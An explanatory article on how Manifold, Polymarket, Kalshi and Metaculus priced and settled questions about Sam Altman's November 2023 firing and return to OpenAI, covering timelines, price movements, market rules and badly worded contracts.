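# Prediction markets on Sam Altman's return to OpenAI, November 2023

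## The firing, and the sites that took bets on it

OpenAI is the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT. On Friday 17 November 2023 its board fired Sam Altman, its chief executive and one of its founders, and by the following Tuesday night the company had agreed to take him back. In between, hundreds of people bet money or play money on whether he would return, or made forecasts about it. Most of them used Manifold, Polymarket, Kalshi or Metaculus. The first three are prediction markets, where people trade contracts whose payout depends on whether a stated event happens. Metaculus collects forecasts but has no trading.

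A price from that week means little without knowing what its traders had already read. The main events ran as follows.

- Friday 17 November. OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was leaving as chief executive and as a director because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Robison (2023), in *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO*, had the story at 3:40 p.m. Eastern time. Greg Brockman, the company's president, quit hours later.
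- Saturday 18 November. Reports of a return began. Clark, Mascarenhas and Gardizy, in *If Sam Altman Returns to OpenAI, Board Will Go*, wrote that Altman was discussing one while large investors pressed the board to reverse itself. Oreskovic (2023), in *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup*, relayed a report by The Verge that the board had agreed "in principle" to resign and reinstate him, then wavered and let a 5 p.m. Pacific deadline pass.
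- Sunday 19 November. Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate. That night Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, told staff that Altman would not be back and that Emmett Shear, co-founder of the video site Twitch, would be interim chief executive. Robison (2023), in *OpenAI names Twitch cofounder Emmett Shear new interim CEO*, carried the news at 11:55 p.m. Eastern. Bloomberg had reported, minutes before the news broke, that Murati was trying to rehire Altman.
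- Monday 20 November. Around 3 a.m. Eastern, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Microsoft had hired Altman and Brockman to run a research group. By late morning more than 500 of about 700 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned, as Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, reported. Sutskever was among them.
- Tuesday 21 November. OpenAI announced a "deal in principle" for Altman's return under a new board. Axios' *OpenAI chaos* (2023) times the statement at just after 10 p.m.
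- Wednesday 29 November. Altman formally resumed the job. Altman and Taylor, in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, published the messages they had sent to staff that afternoon. Bret Taylor was the new chair.

Sources disagree about some of these dates, mostly because so much happened around midnight. Axios puts Microsoft's offer on the 19th and Shear's appointment on the 20th, while Good Morning America's *4 days from fired to re-hired* (2023) puts both on the 19th. The confusion over Microsoft's offer probably arose because 3 a.m. in New York is midnight in California. The time stamps show that Shear's appointment came first and Microsoft's offer about three hours later. The Tuesday agreement has the same problem, since 10 p.m. in California was already Wednesday in New York and London. Altman's return also has two possible dates, that of the agreement and that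 of his formal return eight days later, and the gap mattered when the sites had to settle the bets.

### Reading a price as a chance

A contract of this kind has Yes shares and No shares. On Polymarket and Kalshi, a winning share pays $1 and a losing share pays nothing. Traders can sell their shares before the contract resolves. Fortune (2024) describes Polymarket's users as buying and selling shares in an outcome, with the bet resolved only once the event has happened.

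Suppose a Yes share costs *p* dollars and a trader believes the event has probability *q*. With probability *q* the trader gains 1 − *p*, and with probability 1 − *q* the trader loses *p*. The expected profit is therefore

*q*(1 − *p*) − (1 − *q*)*p* = *q* − *p*.

Traders expect to profit from buying Yes if their *q* is above the price, and from buying No if it is below. Their trades push the price up or down until neither side wants to buy more at that price. This is why people read the price as the market's estimate of the chance, or implied probability. When Yes shares in Polymarket's main contract stood at 55 cents, CoinDesk's *Polymarket Traders Betting on Sam Altman's Fate Have Become Bipolar* (2023) reported a 55% chance of a return.

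CoinDesk's *Sam Altman to Return as OpenAI CEO Following In-Principle Agreement* (2023) described a Polymarket user who had bought Yes shares at an average of 46 cents. Each share would pay $1 if Altman returned, a gain of about 117%, and nothing if he did not. The purchase made sense to anyone who put the chance of his return above 46%. On 22 November, with the agreement public, CoinDesk showed the user up 114%. The gain was slightly below 117% because Polymarket had not yet settled the contract and a share was still worth a little over 98 cents. The holding was then worth $10,703, so the original stake must have been about $5,000.

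A contract's price only approximates the probability of the event. A trader who expects to wait weeks for the money, or who worries about how the site will settle the question, will not pay 99 cents for a contract that is almost certain to pay a dollar. In a thinly traded contract, the price may also reflect the opinions of only two or three people.

### Four sites, four ways of getting a number

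Manifold used play money called mana (Ṁ). Anyone with an account could write a question and immediately open it to traders, and the author normally decided which answer was correct. A formula called an automated market maker set the prices. It would sell Yes or No shares at any time, and it raised the price of Yes whenever someone bought it. In one of the site's Altman markets, a purchase of Ṁ20 was enough to move the chance from 11% to 12%. Manifold did not forbid betting on inside knowledge, and one trader in its market *Will Sam Altman be the CEO of OpenAI* joked that a few mana lost on No was the price of finding out who the OpenAI insiders were.

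Polymarket ran the largest real-money market on the boardroom fight. Its traders used cryptocurrency and traded with each other through an order book, a running list of offers to buy and sell. In a late trade shown on Struct, a site that lists Polymarket trades, one trader bought 4,634.12 Yes shares at 98.4 cents each. Three people buying No at about 1.6 cents a share and one person selling 39.96 Yes shares took the other side, and their amounts add up to exactly 4,634.12. When a Yes buyer meets a No buyer, their payments total $1 per pair of shares, and whoever turns out to be right collects it. Polymarket's staff chose and listed the contracts. The site was unregistered, and a settlement with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, barred it from doing business in the United States, as Cryptonewz (2023) reported a few weeks before the firing.

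Kalshi, by contrast, was a registered US exchange that took dollars. It also used an order book. As a registered exchange, it had to certify each contract to the CFTC, or ask for approval, before listing it. Its rules for the OpenAI contract barred anyone holding "material, non-public information" and employees of the "Source Agencies", which here meant OpenAI. Many of the people who knew most about the negotiations therefore could not legitimately trade the contract.

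On Metaculus, forecasters with free accounts entered a probability and could revise it at any time. The site's headline figure, the community prediction, was a median that gave recent forecasts more weight. A median isn't affected by how far outlying forecasts are from the rest. On the Altman question it finished at 99%, while the plain average was 97%. Forecasters earned points under a proper scoring rule, which gives people the best score on average when they state the probability they believe. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (2023) relays an old complaint that the rule rewarded honesty but gave little reason to work hard on any single question, since making quick guesses on a thousand questions would earn more points than spending an hour researching one. Metaculus introduced separate scores for accuracy and for performance against other forecasters at about this time, partly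 to address that complaint.

These arrangements determined how soon each site had a question up. Manifold required no approval, so a new market could open within minutes of the news. Astral Codex Ten shows that Manifold also had a market on Altman's position that had been open since September, and its price could react to the firing immediately. Polymarket needed only a decision by its own staff. CoinDesk's *OpenAI CEO Drama Makes a Market for Blockchain Betters* (2023) counted eight contracts on the affair by Sunday. On Metaculus, moderators reviewed proposed questions before they opened.

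Kalshi had to certify its contract with the CFTC before listing it. In self-certification, an exchange tells the CFTC that it plans to list a contract and may go ahead if the regulator does not object (O'Boyle, 2025, *Kalshi Self-Certifies To Offer Politics, Economics Parlays*). The exchange can list the contract on the next business day, according to InGame. Altman was fired on a Friday afternoon, so Kalshi could list its contract on Monday at the earliest. CFTC's *Designated Contract Market Products* (2023) dates the certification to Monday 20 November, and Kalshi opened trading at 4:45 that afternoon, Eastern time. By then Shear had the job, Microsoft had made its offer and most of OpenAI's staff had signed the letter. Kalshi therefore has no prices for the weekend, when the outcome looked least certain, which matters when comparing its record with the other sites'.

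### What the questions asked, and how big they grew

The table lists the main questions about who would run OpenAI. The Polymarket figures come from Struct, except those for the Shear contract, which come from CoinDesk.

| Site | Terms of the question | Opened | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | Altman "resumes his role as CEO of OpenAI" by 31 December 2023 | Trading by 19 November | About $367,000; 225 traders; 1,710 trades |
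| Polymarket | Shear is chief executive at the end of the week | Trading by 20 November | About $40,000 by 22 November |
| Kalshi | Altman is "announced as the next permanent CEO of OpenAI" by 31 December 2024 | 20 November, 4:45 p.m. Eastern | $72,692 across all candidates |
| Metaculus | "Will Sam Altman return to OpenAI as CEO before 2026?" | Undated | 179 forecasters |
| Manifold | "Will Sam Altman be the CEO of OpenAI at the end of 2024?" | Undated | 633 traders; Ṁ520,000 |

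Kalshi's *OpenAI new CEO by December 2024?* (2023) offered the same terms on Murati, Shear and Kyle Vogt, co-founder of the driverless-car company Cruise. An interim appointment did not count for any of them. The total in the table is from the same Kalshi source as it stood after the market closed. Metaculus' *Will Sam Altman return to OpenAI as CEO before 2026?* had a companion question, "Who will be the next non-interim CEO of OpenAI?" A question linked to the companion is dated 18 November (Metaculus, 2023).

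A person with consistent beliefs would have given these questions different probabilities. If Altman returned by the end of 2023, he had also returned before 2026, so the Metaculus figure should never have been lower than Polymarket's. Manifold's question can't be ordered this way, because Altman could have come back in November 2023 and left again the next summer, which would have meant Yes on Polymarket and No on Manifold. Differences between the sites' figures are therefore weak evidence that one site's users were better forecasters than another's.

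The sites also opened many smaller markets. CoinDesk's list for Polymarket that Sunday includes whether Altman would face criminal charges by 30 November, whether he would announce a new company by the 24th, and whether Sutskever would still be at OpenAI on 1 January. The contract in Struct's *Will Sam Altman tweet by Sunday* drew ten traders and about $4,000. Struct's *Sam Altman back on OpenAI board by Nov 30*, about the board seat he had also lost, drew 47 traders and about $15,000. Kalshi's *But can they predict which board members will survive the coming purge?* describes markets Kalshi added on whether Altman would start a company and which directors would leave. Interest on Manifold was mostly in why the board had fired Altman, and its market on that question reached Ṁ1.7 million, more than three times the figure for the market in the table. Manifold's *Who will be on OpenAI's board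 of directors* was about the board's membership a full year ahead.

Trading volume counts a share every time it changes hands, so $367,000 of volume does not mean that traders had $367,000 at risk at any one time. CoinDesk's figure of more than $250,000 for the eight Polymarket contracts on Sunday measures liquidity, the money available to trade against at a given moment, and can't be compared directly with the later volumes. Struct's page for the contract *Will Sam Altman sue OpenAI* shows $2 million in volume from 209 trades by 34 people, but most of the listed trades were for a few dollars or less. That total is hard to believe, and it is not good enough evidence to call the lawsuit the most popular bet of the week.

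The main contract's total also includes trading after the news was out. CoinDesk reported a volume of $210,579 on 21 November and a little over $275,000 in the early hours of the 22nd, after OpenAI had announced the agreement. Up to a quarter of the final volume therefore came from trades made when the outcome was almost certain. The final volume averages about $1,600 per trader, but on the morning of the 22nd one user held Yes shares worth $44,777, while the largest No holding had shrunk to $616.

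## How prices moved between 17 and 22 November 2023

Press reports and the sites' own pages give about a dozen prices for Altman's return in the days after he was fired. Each is the price at a single moment, and they are often hours apart. The table lists the main ones in order, in Eastern time, with the nearest news event beside each.

| Time (Eastern) | Site | Chance of a return | Nearest news |
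|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday 18 November | Manifold | Unlikely (within a year) | The firing |
| Saturday evening or Sunday | Manifold | 50% | Reports of talks on a return |
| Monday, about 2:45 a.m. | Polymarket | 10% | Shear's appointment |
| Monday, by midday | Polymarket | Low of 18% | Microsoft's offer; Sutskever's apology; staff letter |
| Monday afternoon | Polymarket | 48–53% | Staff letter |
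| Monday evening to Tuesday morning | Kalshi | About 60% | Continuing talks |
| Tuesday, about 2:30 a.m. | Polymarket | 55% | Bloomberg story on the talks |
| Tuesday afternoon | Kalshi | Peak of 88% | Continuing talks |
| Tuesday, close of trading | Kalshi | 76% | Agreement not yet public |
| Wednesday, by 3:26 a.m. | Polymarket | About 98% | Agreement, announced about 1 a.m. |

Two of these times are inferences. CoinDesk's stories with the 10% and 55% prices are stamped 7:44 a.m. on the 20th and 7:33 a.m. on the 21st, with no time zone. The stamps are probably in UTC, five hours ahead of New York, because CoinDesk marked its updates on the 22nd in UTC and its story of the 20th doesn't mention that Microsoft had hired Altman. That news was almost five hours old by 7:44 a.m. Eastern, so a reporter writing then would very likely have mentioned it.

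### From the firing to Sunday night

Manifold's September market has prices from both before and after the firing. According to the Astral Codex Ten article *Multiple Alt-ernatives*, the price collapsed when the board fired Altman, rose with the first plan to bring him back, fell when that plan failed and rose again with the second. The graph embedded in the article shows a gradual decline from October onwards, but the article says this is probably a bug. On Manifold itself, the price was steady until the day of the firing.

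On Saturday, Manifold's traders thought Altman was unlikely to return within a year. They favoured Murati to become permanent chief executive, and their leading guess was that Altman would found another company. The odds of a return rose sharply that weekend. A commenter in an online discussion of the firing reported Manifold odds of 50% that Altman would return as chief executive and 38% that he would start another AI company. The comment is undated, but it mentions press reports that Altman might come back by forcing the board out. Those reports began on Saturday, so the commenter probably wrote it that evening or on Sunday. The comment also doesn't identify the question, so some of the apparent rise could come from comparing two different questions.

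Capital Brief's *Altman will not return to OpenAI, Emmett Shear to be interim CEO* collected Sunday's reports as they came in, first that Altman was in talks, then that he was at the office, then that Murati planned to rehire him, and finally that he was not coming back. *OpenAI*, a chronology of the weekend by the blogger thezvi, adds that the board let a second deadline to resign pass at 5 p.m. Pacific (8 p.m. Eastern). Bloomberg published its story about Murati's plan at 11:16 p.m. Eastern, and 39 minutes later Robison published a story saying that Shear had the job.

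By about 2:45 a.m. on Monday, a Yes share in Polymarket's main contract cost 10 cents. CoinDesk wrote that the outcome had "flipped over the course of Sunday U.S. time" when Bloomberg reported Shear's appointment, which implies that traders had previously thought a return more likely than not. But the appointment became public only shortly before midnight in New York, so some of the fall could have come earlier, perhaps when the 8 p.m. deadline passed. Microsoft's offer probably didn't contribute, since Nadella didn't announce it until 2:53 a.m. When a Yes share cost 10 cents, traders gave a 24% chance that Altman would announce a new company by Friday, more than twice the chance they gave his return to OpenAI by the end of the year.

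### Monday's recovery and Tuesday's rise

CoinDesk reported that Polymarket's Yes shares fell as low as 18 cents by midday on Monday, rose back to 50 and then stayed between 48 and 53 cents through the afternoon. The 18-cent low covers only the US business day, so it is consistent with the 10-cent price the night before.

At 8:15 that morning, Sutskever wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. The staff letter followed. Thezvi first counted signatures from 505 of 770 employees and later reported a claimed total of about 650. Traders could read Microsoft's offer as making Altman's return less likely, because it gave him a reason to stay away, or more likely, because it gave OpenAI's staff somewhere to go, which they used as a threat in the letter.

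CoinDesk says only that the low of 18% came "by mid-day", so it is unclear whether it came before or after the employees' letter, which was public by late morning. The letter might explain the recovery if the low came at nine. If it came at noon, traders were giving Altman an 18% chance when most of the company was already demanding his return.

Late on Monday the price rose further, to 55 cents, only slightly above its afternoon range. CoinDesk linked this rise to a Bloomberg story about intensive negotiations to reunite the company. It did not link the much larger climb from 18 to 50 cents to any single story.

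Polymarket's contract on Shear gives some idea of when traders expected Altman to return. Struct's *Emmett Shear still CEO of OpenAI by end of week* says the contract would resolve to Yes if Shear was still chief executive at the end of Sunday 26 November. Yes shares fell as low as 32 cents on Monday but cost 68 cents early on Tuesday, when the main contract was at 55. Because Shear could not still be chief executive if Altman had taken the job back, the 68-cent price implied at most a 32% chance of a return by the 26th. At least 23 of the main contract's 55 percentage points therefore had to come from a return between 27 November and 31 December. Either traders expected long negotiations, or the price in the smaller Shear contract was inaccurate. OpenAI announced the agreement on Altman's return less than 24 hours after these Tuesday prices.

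Kalshi's contract had opened by then, and Kalshi reported that Altman's Yes price stayed near 60 cents for most of Monday evening and Tuesday morning, reached 88 cents on Tuesday afternoon and closed at 76 cents. *Betting on Sam Altman*, a newsletter Gutierrez and O'Malley wrote on Tuesday, supports these figures, giving 59% that morning and 78% late in the afternoon. Kalshi doesn't connect the jump to 88 cents with any particular report. Its traders also thought Altman was unlikely to start a new company, though that had looked plausible on Sunday night. Yes shares in Kalshi's market on that question peaked at 9 cents on Tuesday.

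Polymarket's price probably passed 60 cents before the agreement too. One user with a large Yes holding had paid an average of 65 cents a share, according to CoinDesk, so at least some of those shares were bought at 65 cents or more. The user with the largest No holding, who traded under the name Ilya Sutskever, had lost 94% of the stake, or about $10,000. If a No share was worth about 2 cents by then, this user had paid an average of about 33 cents, equivalent to a Yes price of about 67 cents. The purchases are undated and could have been made over the weekend, before Shear's appointment, or on Tuesday. The Yes holder's average could also include some expensive shares bought after the announcement.

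### Why the sites differed

Early on Tuesday, Polymarket was at 55% and Kalshi at about 60%. That gap is roughly what one would expect from their rules. Polymarket's contract required Altman to resume the job by the end of 2023, while Kalshi's required only an announcement by the end of 2024. But Kalshi's also required him to be the *next* permanent chief executive, so the board could have ruled him out by permanently appointing someone else first.

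A trader might have tried to profit from the gap by buying Yes on Polymarket for 55 cents and No on Kalshi for about 40. The pair would cost 95 cents and pay a dollar if Altman returned in 2023 or never returned. But both halves would lose if OpenAI rehired him in 2024, and the 5-cent profit compensated the trader for that risk. Polymarket was also off limits to Americans, so Kalshi's US customers could not lawfully buy the Polymarket half. Because few people could trade on both sites, the prices could stay apart.

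The wording of Manifold's question about the end of 2024 mattered more after the agreement. On the market's page, which shows a 93% chance, one trader asked why the figure wasn't above 95%. Others replied that the end of 2024 was a long way off and that Altman "could rejoin but leave within a year". Polymarket's traders didn't face that risk, and their price was about 98 cents within two and a half hours of the announcement.

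The wording also affected Manifold's odds on Shear. On Sunday night, a post titled *Emmett Shear to be interim CEO of OpenAI* noted that Manifold was "not totally convinced" by the news. The post attributed this mainly to the fact that Shear's appointment was temporary, while the question was about a permanent CEO. Someone comparing that price with the headlines could easily have concluded that traders doubted the reports.

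Trading hours produced a bigger gap than any of these differences. Kalshi closed on Tuesday before the agreement became public, with Altman at 76 cents, while Polymarket stayed open. At 3:26 a.m. on Wednesday, Kalshi's last price was about 22 points below Polymarket's, but nobody who had seen the announcement would have sold at 76 cents.

These markets were also small. Kalshi's contract was open for about 41 hours and had a total volume of $72,692, or less than $1,800 an hour across four candidates. On Polymarket, traders had put $210,579 through the main contract by early Tuesday. One determined buyer could have caused a five-point gap between markets of this size.

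### Whether prices moved before the news

People might make three claims about the speed of these markets, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that prices moved before any public report, perhaps because insiders were trading. The second is that prices adjusted to reports within minutes. The third is that traders weighed conflicting reports better than an ordinary reader could.

Manifold's price gave no visible warning of the firing, which counts against the idea that prices moved first. A suitable market was already open, and Manifold allowed betting on inside knowledge. The directors who voted for the firing knew about it before it became public, and thezvi writes that Murati had known since Thursday night. Yet the price was steady until the day of the firing, perhaps because nobody who knew cared about winning play money.

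The best hint that a price moved before the news comes from the market on the end of 2024. A trader betting on No asked why the price was so high and whether there had been news of a possible return. The comments on Manifold have no times but seem to run from newest to oldest, with reactions to the agreement near the top. The question is near the bottom, below a purchase at 11%, so it probably dates from early in the affair, perhaps Saturday, when the first reports of a possible return came out. If the trader asked before those reports, the price had moved first, but the trader may have asked a few minutes after them without having seen the news.

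The price on Kalshi peaked at 88 cents on Tuesday, hours before the announcement, which could also suggest inside knowledge. But the negotiations were public, and the price fell back to 76 cents before the deal. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, citing Wired, reports that a new Polymarket account made a large and profitable bet on Altman's return two days after the firing. Newspapers had been writing about a possible return since Saturday.

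The evidence that prices responded quickly to published news is stronger, though the surviving timestamps are too coarse to show whether prices moved within minutes. Polymarket's price was down to 10 cents less than three hours after Robison's story about Shear, and up to about 98 cents within two and a half hours of the agreement. The limit is tighter for Manifold, where traders were evidently already pricing in Shear by 9:30 p.m. Pacific, 35 minutes after Robison's story, when the post about Shear described the news as still breaking.

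Other markets responded to the same events. *Worldcoin's price seesaws* (Weiss, 2023) followed the token of a cryptocurrency project that Altman had founded. The token fell from about $2.04 to $1.84 after the firing, climbed to $2.54 on Sunday as the board considered reinstating him, and was at $2.29 on Monday morning, after Shear's appointment and Microsoft's offer. It traded all weekend, as Polymarket's contracts did. Microsoft's shares, which could not trade over the weekend, fell about 1% in after-hours trading on Friday and were back near their previous level on Monday morning, according to thezvi. Prediction markets put a number on the specific question of whether Altman would return, while Worldcoin's price also depended on how he might do at Microsoft or anywhere else.

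### What a proper test would need

To find out whether prices led the news, a researcher would need the exact times of every trade and of the first public report of each event. The trade times are easier to get, because Polymarket's trades are on a public blockchain and the main contract had only 1,710 of them. Struct's *Sam back as CEO of OpenAI* lists trades from the contract but gives their age only as "2y", so a researcher would have to get the times from the blockchain.

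First reports are harder to identify. CoinDesk credited Bloomberg with the news of Shear's appointment, while TechCentral's *Sam Altman will not return to OpenAI* (2023) credited The Information. Reporters also often post a story on social media before publishing the article. If a test used Robison's time of 11:55 p.m. but a rival had posted the news at 11:45, traders' reactions to the earlier post would look like predictions.

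With both sets of times, the researcher could measure how much of each price move came before the report. Let *p*₀ be the last price before the report, *p*₋₆₀ the price an hour earlier and *p*₆₀ the price an hour later. The share of the move that came first is

(*p*₀ − *p*₋₆₀) / (*p*₆₀ − *p*₋₆₀).

Suppose a price rose from 20 to 50 cents over the two hours and had reached 35 when the report came out. The share of the rise that came before the report would be 15/30, or half. A share near zero would mean that traders had waited for the news. The researcher would also need to look at hours without news, because prices in small markets also move then, and one large order can look like trading on a leak.

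Sunday night's price movements would be hard to interpret even with perfect records. Bloomberg's report on Murati's plan and Robison's report on Shear came 39 minutes apart and had opposite implications for Altman's return, so the hour after one overlaps with the hour before the other. A price move before any article appeared also wouldn't prove inside knowledge, because Altman posted a photo on Sunday of himself wearing a visitor's pass at OpenAI's offices, and anyone could have seen it and bought Yes.

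Nobody appears to have published a test of this kind for the Altman contracts, so there are no good grounds for saying that prices moved before the news was reported.

The Brier score gives a rough measure of how well traders judged the conflicting reports. It is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, counting Yes as 1 and No as 0, so lower is better. Altman did return, so a price of 10 cents scores (1 − 0.10)² = 0.81. Polymarket's reported prices of 10, 18, 50 and 55 cents average about 0.48. Forecasting 50% every time, regardless of the news, would have scored 0.25. Kalshi's prices of 60, 78 and 76 cents average about 0.09, but they come from later in the week, when a return looked more likely.

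This comparison is harsh on Polymarket. CoinDesk reported a low because it was striking, and an average over every hour would probably look better. Altman's return also does not show that 10% was a bad estimate on Sunday night, since events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. But the reported prices do not support the idea that Polymarket's traders understood the situation despite the confusion. On Monday, when their price ranged from 18 to 53 cents, thezvi wrote, after reading the same reports, that the affair was "very much not over". A proper comparison of traders with readers would have required asking readers for their own probabilities at the same moments, across many disputes of this kind.

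## How the bets were settled, and which questions were badly worded

By the early hours of Wednesday 22 November, OpenAI, Altman and Nadella had all announced Altman's return, but Polymarket had not yet paid the people who had bet on it. CoinDesk explained that this was because nobody had posted a result to UMA, the blockchain-based service that Polymarket used to settle its contracts.

### Polymarket's main contract

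A program on a blockchain can hold traders' money and pay it out, but it has no way of checking the news. UMA supplies the missing fact through an "optimistic oracle", which accepts a proposed answer unless somebody objects. Polymarket described the steps in its older documentation:

1. When Polymarket creates a contract, a program automatically sends the question to UMA.
2. Someone proposes an answer and puts up a bond.
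3. Anyone who disagrees has two hours to dispute the answer. If nobody does, it stands and the winners can collect.
4. If someone does dispute it, the program sends UMA the same question again and waits for a new answer. This prevents one mistaken or malicious objection from holding up the payment.
5. If someone disputes the second answer as well, the holders of UMA's tokens vote.

Polymarket's administrators could also restart the process or, in an emergency, settle the contract themselves after a two-day delay.

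The bond discourages people from proposing an answer too soon. Polymarket now typically sets it at $750, and a proposer who is wrong or early loses all of it. A proposer who is right gets it back with a reward. If the bond is *B*, the reward is *r* and the answer has a chance *q* of standing, proposing it is profitable on average only when

*q* > *B* / (*B* + *r*).

With a $750 bond and a reward of, say, $10, the proposer would need to be about 98.7% sure. Someone with thousands of winning shares has another reason to propose, which is to get paid sooner.

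The main contract required Altman to resume the job, which he did not formally do until November 29, so a cautious proposer had good reason to wait. Even a proposal made right after the announcement, at about 1 a.m. Eastern, could not have settled the contract before about 3 a.m., because there was a two-hour challenge period. That was only about half an hour before CoinDesk reported the contract as unresolved, at 3:26.

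CoinDesk also recalled a Polymarket contract that had gone to a vote five months earlier. After the submersible Titan disappeared on a dive to the wreck of the Titanic, traders bet on whether searchers would find the Titan by 23 June 2023. The contract drew 807 traders and $2 million in volume. Under the rules, searchers didn't have to recover the vessel, though finding pieces "but not the cabin which contains the vessel's passengers" would not count. The US Coast Guard found pieces and concluded that the Titan had imploded, killing all five people on board. UMA's voters chose Yes, and critics told DL News that this contradicted the fine print. The rules didn't specify what would count as finding the cabin if it no longer existed. In one of the last trades, someone sold 19,413 No shares for $194, which would have been worth $19,413 if the vote had gone the other way.

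The Titan vote also led to complaints that a few large token holders controlled UMA's decisions. A May 2026 *Wall Street Journal* investigation, as reported by The Defiant, gives those complaints some support. It found that the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes in most disputed Polymarket markets, and that in about one in five disputes, at least one voter had a financial stake in the result. These conflicts of interest don't show that the conflicted votes changed any outcomes. UMA has since restricted proposals to approved addresses and allowed longer challenge periods for complicated or subjective questions.

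In June 2026, a dispute much like the one Altman's contract might have caused went to a vote. The contract was about a bitcoin sale by the company Strategy. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* quotes traders who were furious with the result, including one who argued that the transaction date should have counted, not the disclosure date.

There is no sign that anyone formally challenged the result of the Altman contract. When the Titan contract was disputed, Polymarket put a notice at the top of its rules, and Struct shows no such notice for the Altman contract. The last trades don't suggest a dispute either. One user bought 5,293.81 Yes shares at 99.9 cents each, risking about $5,289 to make a little over $5. Another paid $5 for 5,000 No shares, a bet at odds of about a thousand to one. Struct gives no settlement date, but the date affected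 only how long the winners waited for their money, since the agreement and the formal return both came well before the deadline.

CoinDesk named three of the people waiting. Xinako, who claims on X to be an investor based in China, had bought Yes at an average of 65 cents and was up $14,956. Berkeleyverse had bought at 46 cents and was up about $5,700. The Sutskever account had lost about $10,000. CoinDesk wrote that some traders had won more than $10,000, but Xinako was the only one of these three who had.

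The profits were still on paper. Xinako could have sold at once for about 98 cents a share, or waited for the full dollar and made roughly $1,000 more. Struct lists no fees for the contract, so every dollar one trader made came from another. Xinako and Berkeleyverse had together made about twice what the Sutskever account had lost, so all the other traders combined were down by about $10,700.

### Two contracts with a deadline of 26 November

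The main contract's deadline was late enough that its vague wording caused no problems. But Polymarket's contract on Emmett Shear expired on Sunday 26 November, after the agreement but three days before Altman formally took over. It would resolve to Yes if Shear remained "in the official position of CEO of OpenAI" until 11:59 that night, and to No if he had "stepped down, been replaced, or otherwise ceased holding the position" before then.

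On a literal reading, Yes had a good case. OpenAI had agreed in principle that Altman would return, and its announcement gave no date for Shear's departure. On the 22nd, CoinDesk described Altman as "set to return", which suggests he wasn't yet in the job. The case for No was that OpenAI had publicly chosen someone else, so it had replaced Shear in every sense that mattered to traders. No would have been right even on the literal reading if Shear gave up the post between the 22nd and the 26th and left it empty until Altman's formal return, as he may have done.

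The last trades valued No shares at between 99.5 and 99.8 cents, so Polymarket almost certainly resolved the contract to No, though Struct's listing gives neither the formal result nor the reasoning behind it. One user had earlier bought 80 Yes shares at 5 cents each, then sold them for 0.2 cents each. CoinDesk put the contract's volume at about $40,000 early on November 22, and the final volume was $93,000, so more than half the trading took place after the agreement was public, compared with at most a quarter in the main contract. Some of the late trading may have come from people who disagreed about the words "official position", but the totals don't separate those trades from holders cashing out.

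Polymarket's staff knew how to avoid this problem and did so in another contract from the same crisis. The contract on whether Altman would rejoin the board specified that an announcement by 30 November would be enough "regardless of when his rejoining goes into effect". The Shear contract needed a similar sentence. By the following autumn, Polymarket was using one in a contract on whether Altman would stop being chief executive in the last months of 2024. That contract would resolve to Yes as soon as anyone announced his resignation or firing, whatever the effective date.

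The contract on OpenAI's directors was much clearer. Polymarket named the four people on the board as of 19 November: Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. For a Yes, all four had to resign or be replaced by the 26th. D'Angelo kept a seat on the new board beside Taylor and the economist Larry Summers, so the correct result was No whichever date one uses for the handover. Struct doesn't list the outcome. The rules defined resignation as officially stepping down, and there was no announcement that D'Angelo had done so. A Yes holder could still have argued that OpenAI had dissolved the old board and given D'Angelo a new position, since the company called the three men its "new initial board".

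The weakness of this contract was the word "all". Yes paid out only if all four directors left, and only three did. People who bought Yes because they expected the board to lose its fight with Altman lost their bets even though they were right about the fight. Forty-five people traded the contract, with a volume of about $45,000.

### Manifold's question about why the board fired Altman

Polymarket's contracts concerned events that a newspaper could report, but Manifold's largest market of the crisis was about the board's reasons for firing Altman. The board had given only one, that he was "not consistently candid". A leaked memo ruled out some theories without confirming any. According to CoinDesk, it said the firing was not a response to "malfeasance" or to anything in the company's financial, business, safety or security practices.

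The market's creator let users add their own answers. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thought the result showed how hard it is to design a prediction market for a "why" question. People added answers without checking for similar ones, so "for being dishonest" competed with "for being manipulative". By early December the five leading answers, apart from one that the reason would never come out, were all versions of much the same explanation, that the directors thought Altman had manipulated them to get rid of Toner. Traders had reached a firm conclusion, but the graph showed it as several lines that looked like rival theories.

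A reader also couldn't get the combined probability by adding up the answers' prices. Some multiple-choice questions on Manifold have answers that share 100%, while others treat each answer as a separate bet that can win or lose regardless of the rest. This question was the second kind, because the author had promised to resolve every true answer as true. If "he was dishonest" stood at 40% and "he was manipulative" at 35%, a reader who knew only the prices could conclude that the chance of at least one being true was somewhere between 40%, if the second is never true without the first, and 75%, if they can never both be true.

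Paying out on every true answer also rewarded vagueness. "He misled the board" is true whenever "he misled the board about Toner" is true, so the vaguer answer is always at least as likely. Users who wanted to profit from adding an answer therefore did best to make it vague. Somebody eventually added the board's own phrase about candour, which was almost sure to count as true but explained nothing, and the question's author disqualified it.

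Alexander preferred markets in which the author set a short list of answers, including "Other", traders couldn't add to the list, and only one answer could be right. A second Manifold market on the same question used exclusive answers, and its result was much easier to interpret. Traders with strong views thought the cause was Altman's attempt to remove a director rather than, for example, a discovery of artificial general intelligence (AGI).

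An exclusive list works only if it includes the true reason. If the author didn't think of that reason, every serious theory ends up under "Other". Readers could then infer from a 90% price on "Other" that the listed explanations were probably wrong, but they would learn nothing about the right one. Alexander's remedy was for the author to revise the list or for someone to start a new market.

He also liked that the second market, as he understood its rules, let its author divide the credit between answers, for instance 90% to the attempt to remove a director and 10% to worries about AGI. A share in the first answer would then pay 0.9 mana, so someone who had bought it at 0.7 would make 0.2. A share in the AGI answer would pay 0.1, so someone who had bought it at 0.15 would lose 0.05. This suits decisions with more than one cause, but it makes prices harder to interpret. A price of 90% could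 mean either that traders were sure the dispute over the director was nine-tenths of the reason, or that they saw a 90% chance that it was the whole reason and a 10% chance that it had nothing to do with the firing.

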